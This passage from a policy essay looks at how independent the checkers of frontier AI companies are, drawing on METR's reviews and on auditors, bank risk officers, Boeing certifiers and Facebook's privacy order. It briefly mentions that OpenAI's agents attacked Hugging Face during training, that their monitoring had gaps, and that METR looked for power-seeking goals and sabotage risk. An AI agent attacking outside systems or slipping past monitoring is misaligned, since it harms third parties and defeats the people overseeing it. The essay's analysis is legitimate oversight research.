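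On its website, METR describes this work as a brief independent investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". That scope doesn't include what OpenAI's executives knew beforehand, so it leaves open whether staff warnings reached the Safety and Security Committee. California's suit over the break-in might bring out records that settle this. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring of models in training, but it is hard to say how much METR's findings contributed, since the attack itself was reason enough to do so.

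In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and OpenAI said it had since widened the coverage.

### What the reviews leave untested

The table sorts METR's main reviews by subject. None was mainly about governance.

| Review | Technical claim examined | Governance examined | Company's recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Whether models might contribute to a catastrophe | Not a main subject | Published METR's review with its own report |
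| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | Whether the tests could reveal what an attacker might achieve | Not a main subject | Its advisory group received the recommendations and reviewed the testing |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Whether the evidence supported the stated risk | Not a main subject | Revised the report during the review |
| Anthropic's February Risk Report, May 2026 | Whether the evidence supported low risk from automated research | Not a main subject | Planned changes to the public text |
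| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, August 2026 | How and why the agents acted | Not a main subject | Tightened monitoring after the attack |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | How far AI has speeded up progress | Not a main subject | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, November 2026 | Whether risk from automated research was low | In part: whether the company had crossed its own threshold | None yet public in METR's review |

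The last of these reviews comes closest to doing both. METR assessed the risk and questioned how Anthropic had applied one of its own rules, but it did not examine who had the power to act on the findings.

METR's early 2026 report on several companies was also largely technical, judging by the machine-written summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR found no sign of long-term power-seeking goals in models at the participating companies, but warned that its methods for detecting them had limits. The government testing that Brundage and colleagues cite also provides evidence about models and safeguards, not about who makes decisions.

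Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others in October. In *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, Chen (2026) treats Accenture's appointment as the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI development. A large consulting firm is used to checking whether clients follow procedures, so Accenture might be a reasonable choice for the overdue compliance review. But Anthropic would need to show that any other business it has with Accenture did not create the conflict of interest that Homewood and colleagues warn about.

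The material for a review of decision rights already exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally and another on changes to governance. METR's November review dealt with the chapter on automated research, but the section on internal deployment is in the chapter on misaligned models. If Anthropic had declared its threshold crossed and its redactions significant, at least one outside reviewer would have had to see every section. That reviewer could then have asked for the records of a launch that someone on the safety staff had objected to, and found out whether the objection delayed it.

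## What happened when other industries had to keep their checkers independent?

The best evidence on independent checkers comes from outside the AI industry. Outsiders have required or examined the independence of pollution auditors in India, risk officers at banks, Boeing employees who certify aircraft, and privacy staff at Facebook. Only the Indian case was a controlled experiment. Investigators looked into Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing because something had gone badly wrong, so those cases are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often.

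### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. An audit team visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

The scheme had safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could withdraw it if they filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit,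 but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random for the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

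Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and did not depend on pleasing the plant. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

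Auditors working under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers who did the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

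Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

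That last result fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, so their results show only the combined effect. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the auditor's work. If nobody checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee can accept a bribe on top of it or skip the measurements.

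There are some clues about which parts of the new system mattered. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better firms. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the bonuses. They also found tentative signs that auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old rules.

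The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and the researchers very tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The comparison with internal governance is also limited, because a second team can measure the same chimney again ten days later but can't rerun the conversation in which a manager talked a risk officer out of an objection.

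### Risk officers at banks

Many banks went into the 2008 financial crisis with risk staff who lacked the authority to restrain the people making the money. Supervisors then demanded stronger and more independent risk functions. By 2013, most members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, required a bank's risk function to be separate from the businesses that earn revenue. The board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance*, published that year, examined the results at 36 large banks and broker-dealers.

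The banks had changed their formal structures a great deal. Almost all had a chief risk officer who was responsible for the whole firm and had no revenue to generate, and most of these officers reported directly to the chief executive. However, national supervisors judged that only 53% of the banks, and 36% of those in emerging and developing economies, met all the review's criteria for the risk management function. For defining the board's responsibilities, 78% met all the criteria, but the Financial Stability Board noted that this was comparatively easy to do.

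The gaps often concerned who controlled the risk officer's career. Only a few banks involved the chair of the board's risk committee in assessing the officer's performance. The review recommended that the committee approve the officer's pay and budget, and that the officer meet the board regularly without other executives present.

It is hard to know how much of the progress the rules caused. Many banks had gone further than their regulators asked, and the Financial Stability Board suggested that they may have been trying to win back markets' confidence. The review also assessed arrangements rather than results, so it does not show that banks with stronger risk officers took fewer bad risks.

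Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology and life-science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. Its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on 29 April 2022 and moved into a non-executive role that included helping to find her replacement, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Her successor, Kim Olson, did not start until December (Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023)).

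The bank therefore had nobody fully in the post for about eight months, while interest rates were rising and its bonds were losing value, even though the law required it to have a chief risk officer. Congress had relaxed some rules for banks of this size in 2018, but the Virginia Bankers Association, a trade group with an interest in defending that change, points out that this requirement remained.

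The weakness of the role was probably a bigger problem than the vacancy, which drew a lot of press attention. On 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's financial regulator told the bank's board in a confidential letter that the risk function "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature". The letter became public after the collapse.

The board's risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer. It relied heavily on the chief executive to judge her performance, and the audit committee did the same for the head of internal audit. Both practices fell short of what the Financial Stability Board had recommended nine years earlier. Management's own risk committees could only advise, and risk staff had no clear way to challenge the business units' decisions. Executives' bonuses did not clearly depend on managing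 risk well.

Internal audit should have caught some of this. Despite signs that the risk function was weak, the head of audit left it out of the 2020 and 2021 audit plans, and the audit committee did not press for more coverage. The bank had all three lines on its organisation chart, but none made up for the weakness of the others.

The regulators demanded plans to fix these problems by 31 August 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it, according to the official review quoted by bankregblog in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. In that review, published seven weeks after the collapse, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not done enough about the weaknesses they identified, and reported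 that one director had told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise found that the bank had put growth ahead of controls. The bank had also removed hedges that gave some protection against rising interest rates. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary by beSpacific.

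A stronger risk officer might not have saved the bank, since the chief executive and board could still have overruled her. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own supervision. It assigned the review to staff who had not supervised the bank and gave them full access to the records, but it acknowledges that they worked quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

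The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, delegates some of its checks on new aircraft to employees of the manufacturer. More than 1,000 people at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but the law requires them to do this work independently of the company. An engineer may therefore have to withhold approval from a design that her employer wants to sell.

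Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then made changes to protect its certifiers and other safety staff. Its engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. The board created a permanent safety committee, and the company opened an internal channel called Speak Up for confidential complaints. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its certifiers from its design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed a neutral ombudsperson to advise the certifiers.

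Congress also passed a law in 2020 that strengthened the FAA's oversight and ordered an independent panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its certifiers. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024 and drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents.

The panel considered the new structure better than the old one but found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some certifiers said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference. A certifier's career might also stall after she made a decision the company disliked.

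Part of the reorganisation had happened only "on paper". Some engineers told the panel they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures the panel reviewed still described the old structure. Boeing also audited its certifying engineers every year, and an engineer's regular company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, helped judge her certification work.

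The complaints system had a similar flaw. Managers who decided pay and promotions could end up investigating safety reports from their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report anything. Many doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, which can work well if the manager is sympathetic but doesn't help much when the manager is the problem. The panel could not establish whether anyone systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised with managers.

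The FAA did not always support the certifiers either. Its staff described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the certifiers and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. An engineer could therefore risk her manager's displeasure to enforce a rule and then have the FAA overrule her.

When the panel asked Boeing for data on the effect of its reforms, the company provided none, and the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring them. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

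The panel recommended that Boeing produce an action plan within six months. The head of the FAA shortened this to 90 days, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. A senator at the same hearing said that interference with certifiers was still occurring. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)). Accepting them is only a first step, since the panel's main complaint was that Boeing had adopted reforms without fully putting them into practice.

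The report does not estimate how many certifiers faced retaliation. The panel did not investigate the crashes, so the report can't establish whether pressure on certifiers contributed to them. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. Even so, some certifiers feared for their pay and careers despite having legal authority delegated by a regulator, which most corporate risk officers lack.

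### Facebook's privacy committee

In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which judged the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

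The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. In July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter 20-year order, which a court approved in April 2020. Under the new order, a committee of independent directors oversees privacy. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and removing one requires a supermajority, which limits the power of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder.

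Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only the committee can approve or remove them. The officers and Zuckerberg must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order, and anyone who certifies falsely can personally face civil or criminal penalties. The company must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

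The order also changed the outside assessor's job. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can approve or remove it. The assessor must gather its own facts and run its own tests instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and must report to the board's privacy committee every quarter.

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. One dissenter, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business model or financial incentives behind the violations. Facebook would still make its money by collecting personal data for advertising, regardless of who sat on the committee.

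The evidence on the order's effect is mixed. Meta, formerly Facebook, said in 2023 that it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, but spending does not measure how well the programme protects users. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the order. It cited the outside assessor, who had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme that the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public.

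The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order. It also wanted to stop the company from profiting from data about users under 18. Meta called the action a political stunt and challenged it in court.

The assessor's findings are the best evidence that the new order improved on the old one. The regulator received a favourable report under the 2012 order on a period that included a serious failure, whereas under the new order an assessor paid by the same company reported problems that the regulator could act on. The comparison is only suggestive, because the assessor, the rules and public attention had all changed. There is also little public evidence on how often the compliance officers or the committee have stopped or altered a product, which would test their independence more directly.

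### Pay, second checks and consequences

Before things went wrong, each of the four industries had a rule meant to keep its checkers honest or independent. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could serve one plant, large banks had to appoint a chief risk officer, the law required Boeing's certifiers to act independently, and Facebook had an outside assessor. The table compares the arrangements around these rules.

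| Case | Who controlled the checker's pay or job | Who tested the checker's work | What followed a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Nobody routinely | The regulator gave audit reports only a cursory review |
| Gujarat, new rules | A central fund paid a set fee, later adjusted for accuracy | Independent engineers, without warning | The worst polluters faced closure or loss of power |
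| Silicon Valley Bank | The board relied heavily on the chief executive's assessment | Internal audit left the risk function out of its plans for two years | Supervisors were still drafting an enforcement action when the bank failed |
| Boeing after its reforms | Company managers | An annual audit that included the certifier's company supervisor | FAA managers sometimes overruled the certifier |
| Facebook after the 2019 order | The privacy committee could remove compliance officers, and the FTC could remove the assessor | The assessor tested the compliance officers' programme | The FTC alleged violations and Meta went to court |

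These cases differ most clearly in who could reward or punish the checker. The Gujarat experiment took that power away from the plants being audited, and false reports fell sharply. Boeing changed who its certifiers reported to, but company managers still had influence over the certifiers' pay, and fear of retaliation persisted. At Silicon Valley Bank, the chief risk officer's standing with the board depended largely on the opinion of the executive she might have to challenge.

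Checking the checkers also seems to matter. Gujarat's auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements within days. After the FTC required Facebook's assessor to do its own testing, the assessor found weaknesses. In contrast, Boeing had no measure of whether its certifiers had become more independent, and nobody at Silicon Valley Bank audited the risk function in the two years before regulators found it ineffective.

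These comparisons can't establish how much each feature contributed. The success in Gujarat involved a physical quantity that anyone with the right equipment could measure, which would have made honest reporting easier to enforce however the checkers were paid. Other banks with equally weak risk officers may have survived because interest rates did not expose them, and nobody would have written a public report about their governance.

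But the banking case shows that independence is not enough if nobody acts on the findings. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not work for the bank, and it had no say over their pay. They correctly identified its weak risk function, its passive board and the gaps in its internal audit more than nine months before the bank collapsed.

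## Can outside scrutiny make internal independence real?

Silicon Valley Bank failed despite an accurate finding from outside. Outside scrutiny makes internal independence real only if it changes the outcome of arguments inside a company. It could do this by giving safety staff a rule to cite, making managers keep records, getting bad news past those managers, or penalizing false public claims. Each of these depends on conditions that many current mandates don't meet.

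### How scrutiny could change a decision

In the nine-day launch, the evaluation lead wants three more weeks of testing and the head of product wants to ship. If no rule applies, she is an employee disagreeing with her boss, and she will probably lose. Under the EU Code's testing rules, she could make him explain why the run with better tools doesn't count. The company's lawyers might support her, since they would have to defend his explanation to the AI Office. She would also risk less, because she would be asking him to follow a rule rather than to trust her judgement over his.

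For this to work, the rule has to be specific enough to settle the argument. The Code's guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations would help her, but a duty to take "appropriate" measures would not, because both sides could cite it. The company must also not be able to change the rule during the dispute. The state laws are weak on this point, since they let a company amend its framework first and explain later. Finally, the head of product must believe that someone outside the company will eventually check whether it followed the rule.

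The same belief affects what people write down. If a reviewer might ask to see the message that reported the test results to the risk officer, its writer must either include the higher score or leave evidence of having omitted it. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest under a system that included unannounced checks of their readings. But this works only if the reviewer chooses which launches to examine and uses records made at the time.

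Claims of legal privilege could weaken this scrutiny. Anthropic can make METR remove customer data, details of model architecture and material covered by attorney-client privilege, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Privilege protects confidential legal advice, so a company could copy a lawyer into every argument about a launch and then claim that the whole exchange was privileged. A court might reject that claim, but a reviewer invited by the company can only object.

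A direct line to the board or a regulator addresses a different problem, the loss of detail as bad news moves up the company. In the nine-day launch, two scores become a one-line report that the model passed. Whoever receives the news directly must be able to understand it and act on it before the launch. California's quarterly summaries of employees' concerns would be too slow. A regular private meeting between the risk officer and the board is also better than a right to request one, because a request would alert the chief executive that something was wrong.

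Embedded evaluators, such as the METR team at Anthropic, could provide another route. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators following decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and speaking directly to staff. An employee who would never contact a regulator might mention a second test score to an evaluator working nearby. The evaluator would then need to be able to tell someone with the power to delay the launch, and employers would have to face some penalty for trying to identify the source.

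Liability for false statements could help even before anyone goes to court. Suppose a company wants to publish a claim that its chief risk officer reviews every weapons-test result. A careful lawyer would ask her whether this is true, and might discover that she receives only some of them. The pressure to check is stronger when a named person has to certify the claim, as Facebook's compliance officers and chief executive must under its 2019 privacy order. It may also grow when a company sells shares to the public, because American securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

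However, a lie creates liability only if someone can discover it and has a reason to sue. Liability also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that calls its risk officer "empowered" takes much less legal risk than one that promises to show her every result, so liability works best alongside a law that requires specific statements.

### Offices that change nothing

Companies often respond to a vague law by creating an office. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what counted as compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she described how employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies that showed attention to the law, whether or not they changed how managers hired and promoted people. Courts made this symbolic compliance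 more attractive. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges had increasingly accepted such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked.

The EU Code could have a similar effect. It describes an arrangement of committees and officers that the AI Office will presume sufficient. Companies therefore have a good reason to build exactly that arrangement, and officials have a reason to stop asking questions once it exists.

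Adding an auditor doesn't necessarily help. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British public life faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors often couldn't judge the quality of the work itself, so they checked the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations then worked on making themselves easy to audit. At an AI company, an auditor who can't tell whether a weapons test is any good might check only that the "risk officer review" form is signed. The company could then satisfy the auditor by getting every form signed, without improving the reviews.

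But workplace research gives some reason to think that offices can matter. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American private-sector workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Training managers to avoid bias did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Measures that made someone responsible for the result, such as dedicated staff or a committee, had the broadest effects, and other programmes worked better where these measures were in place. The study was observational, and promoting people fairly is very different from judging whether a model is dangerous. Still, it suggests that giving one person the job of monitoring risk may do more than telling everyone to be careful.

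Close attention from regulators seems to help too. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Sites that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records. If AI companies behave similarly, a pledge with no clear penalty, such as the White House accord, will have the least effect on companies with the worst compliance records.

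Informal power is harder to deal with because it can defeat even a genuinely independent structure. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board hadn't accused him of launching an unsafe model, and it gave the staff little explanation, so the episode is not a clean test of safety oversight. But any director or risk officer considering stopping a valuable product now knows that a board with more formal authority than they have had to reverse its decision.

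Rules can weaken informal power to the extent that it comes from control over pay, promotion and information. Boeing's experience suggests that pay matters more than the reporting line. But no rule can stop colleagues from resenting someone whose objection reduced the value of their shares, or a risk officer from hoping for a research job with the people she is supposed to challenge. A reviewer can at least look for the effects, for example by comparing the later careers of people who objected with those of similar people who didn't.

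### Auditors who need the companies

Like a risk officer, an outside auditor can be paid by the company it checks. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

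The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for evaluators' independence. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or pay them more for welcome findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so whether it meets the condition on other business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic. The letter also calls on each company to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one lenient evaluator to mislead the public.

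Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, doubts that its twelve members are independent enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards, shared charitable funders and people who move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. The head of one member organisation, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's written independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating a much better-paid job at a company while writing the report on it.

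Bak-Coleman's most difficult point is that the standard can't remove an evaluator's need for future access. Private funding doesn't remove it either. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months but still depends on Anthropic's invitation.

The best reply is to take the choice of reviewer away from the company, as the Gujarat experiment did. A public body could assign reviewers and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The law would have to guarantee access, so that a company could not shut out a reviewer who had criticized it. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an audit firm's accreditation. Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

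Random assignment works less well when there are few reviewers to choose from. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, but that would exclude some of the people who understand the models best. Candidates also have different kinds of ties, since staff at a safety non-profit may have friends at the company, while a consulting firm may share customers with it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked over their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk. Such ties could make an evaluator too alarmed about AI as easily as too friendly towards a company.

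The shortage is less severe for reviews of internal independence than for tests of models. Interpreting a borderline score on a weapons-related test takes a rare specialist, but a former bank supervisor could find out whether the risk officer received the score. A review team would need perhaps one or two people who could recognise which results mattered. There are also few companies to review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five in its comments on a proposed US framework.

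### Slow reviews, secrets and clean reports

Annual reviews are too slow for the pace of model releases, and testing each finished model doesn't solve this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports that conclusion.

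Reviewers embedded in a company have a chance to see a problem before a launch, but they may come to think like its employees. Rotating them would reduce this risk, though each new team would have to learn how the company works. For slower-moving matters, such as who sets the risk officer's pay, a yearly review is probably enough if its findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

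Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A reviewer with access to several AI companies would be an attractive target, since one successful attack could reveal secrets from all of them.

Reviewers don't need model weights to examine who makes decisions, but some launch records describe dangerous abilities or training methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That may be reasonable for training methods, but it would be a poor way to learn whether someone had pressed the risk officer to withdraw an objection. The answer could depend on the tone of two or three messages, and the company might have built the AI that summarised them.

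Even a competent review can create false confidence. Its report can list what the auditor did not examine, but few people will read that list and the company's press release won't feature it. Officials could make the same mistake as Edelman's judges and treat a clean report as a reason not to investigate.

The alternative is to rely on what companies publish about themselves, which can also create false confidence. A qualified outside opinion is better if readers can see its limits. A modest remedy would be to require any company that publicly cites a review to state in the same place what the review covered and when it expires.

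### Do mandates protect the largest companies?

Some people think requirements like these would mainly help the companies that can afford them. The argument has centred on Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, has become one of the main advocates of binding rules. In June 2026 he called for government powers to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he asked AI companies to accept embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to do the same. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

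One of these proposals would give reviewers more time. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That would be long enough for the narrower kind of internal audit that Gomez and colleagues describe. Amodei also argued that voluntary action would not be enough: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

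David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large laboratories could absorb, especially if they had only one family of models to assess. He said the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

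Fixed costs do favour large companies, though whether they would matter here depends on the rule. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough audit starts at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. That would hardly keep a competitor out. But Sacks would be right if regulators came to expect spending on the scale of Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, which averages at least $200 million a year from each side.

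Thresholds can exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earned over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). A typical start-up would fall well below both financial limits. In October Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he feared that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That is possible, since computing power gets cheaper and more software companies will earn large sums from AI. Legislators could respond by raising the compute threshold over time.

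The two sides may therefore be closer on outside audits of the largest developers than their language suggests, but they still disagree about smaller developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and modify. Exempting small developers would leave that risk unaddressed, while including them would impose the costs Sacks objects to. An exemption makes sense at least for internal separation, because a company of 15 people can't have a risk officer who is meaningfully separate from product development. An outside test of its model would probably be more useful.

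Another version of the capture argument concerns who designs the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but observes that his company is currently winning the race he wants to slow down. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, so the details of a proposal matter more than the motive behind it. The critics have a point about one important detail, the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". Unless the full rules provided otherwise, the company would still choose who examined it.

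*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. Under this approach, a company would organise its safety work however it liked and pay for the harm its products caused. This would avoid paying for offices that change nothing, and a risk officer could argue that a hasty launch might cost the company a lot of money. It might also make people more willing to write down their concerns, because a record of an ignored warning does less damage in court if the company is liable whether or not it was careless. The EU's new strict liability rules for products apply from 9 December 2026, so evidence from Europe may follow.

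However, liability works only after someone has suffered harm and can show what caused it. A company might also go bankrupt before paying all the claims from a catastrophe, which weakens its incentive to prevent the harms that frontier safety frameworks cover. Liability could supplement outside reviews, but it is a poor substitute for them in preventing the worst outcomes.

### Government inspectors and licences

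Other critics think these proposals trust companies too much. A risk officer depends on the company for her salary, however carefully the board words her contract, and a private auditor depends on it for access. On this view, the person who can stop a launch should work for the government. Bak-Coleman notes that embedding evaluators already borrows from the practice of stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Those inspectors represent a public authority and don't need the operator's invitation.

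The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with about five laboratories to cover, relying on government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. But it also warns about weaknesses in the framework it was commenting on. Companies would have to submit models to a federal testing centre before release, but the centre couldn't block a release. A company could also go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the review would become a formality if the centre were understaffed.

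The EU's AI Office is short of staff too. Officials can also come under political pressure. Boeing's certifiers sometimes found that managers at the aviation regulator had sided with the company. A government that wants its country to lead in AI, or wants a model for its own armed forces, might pressure inspectors much as a head of product pressures an evaluation lead. Licensing makes such pressure more consequential, because officials who can refuse a licence can use that power to favour one company over another.

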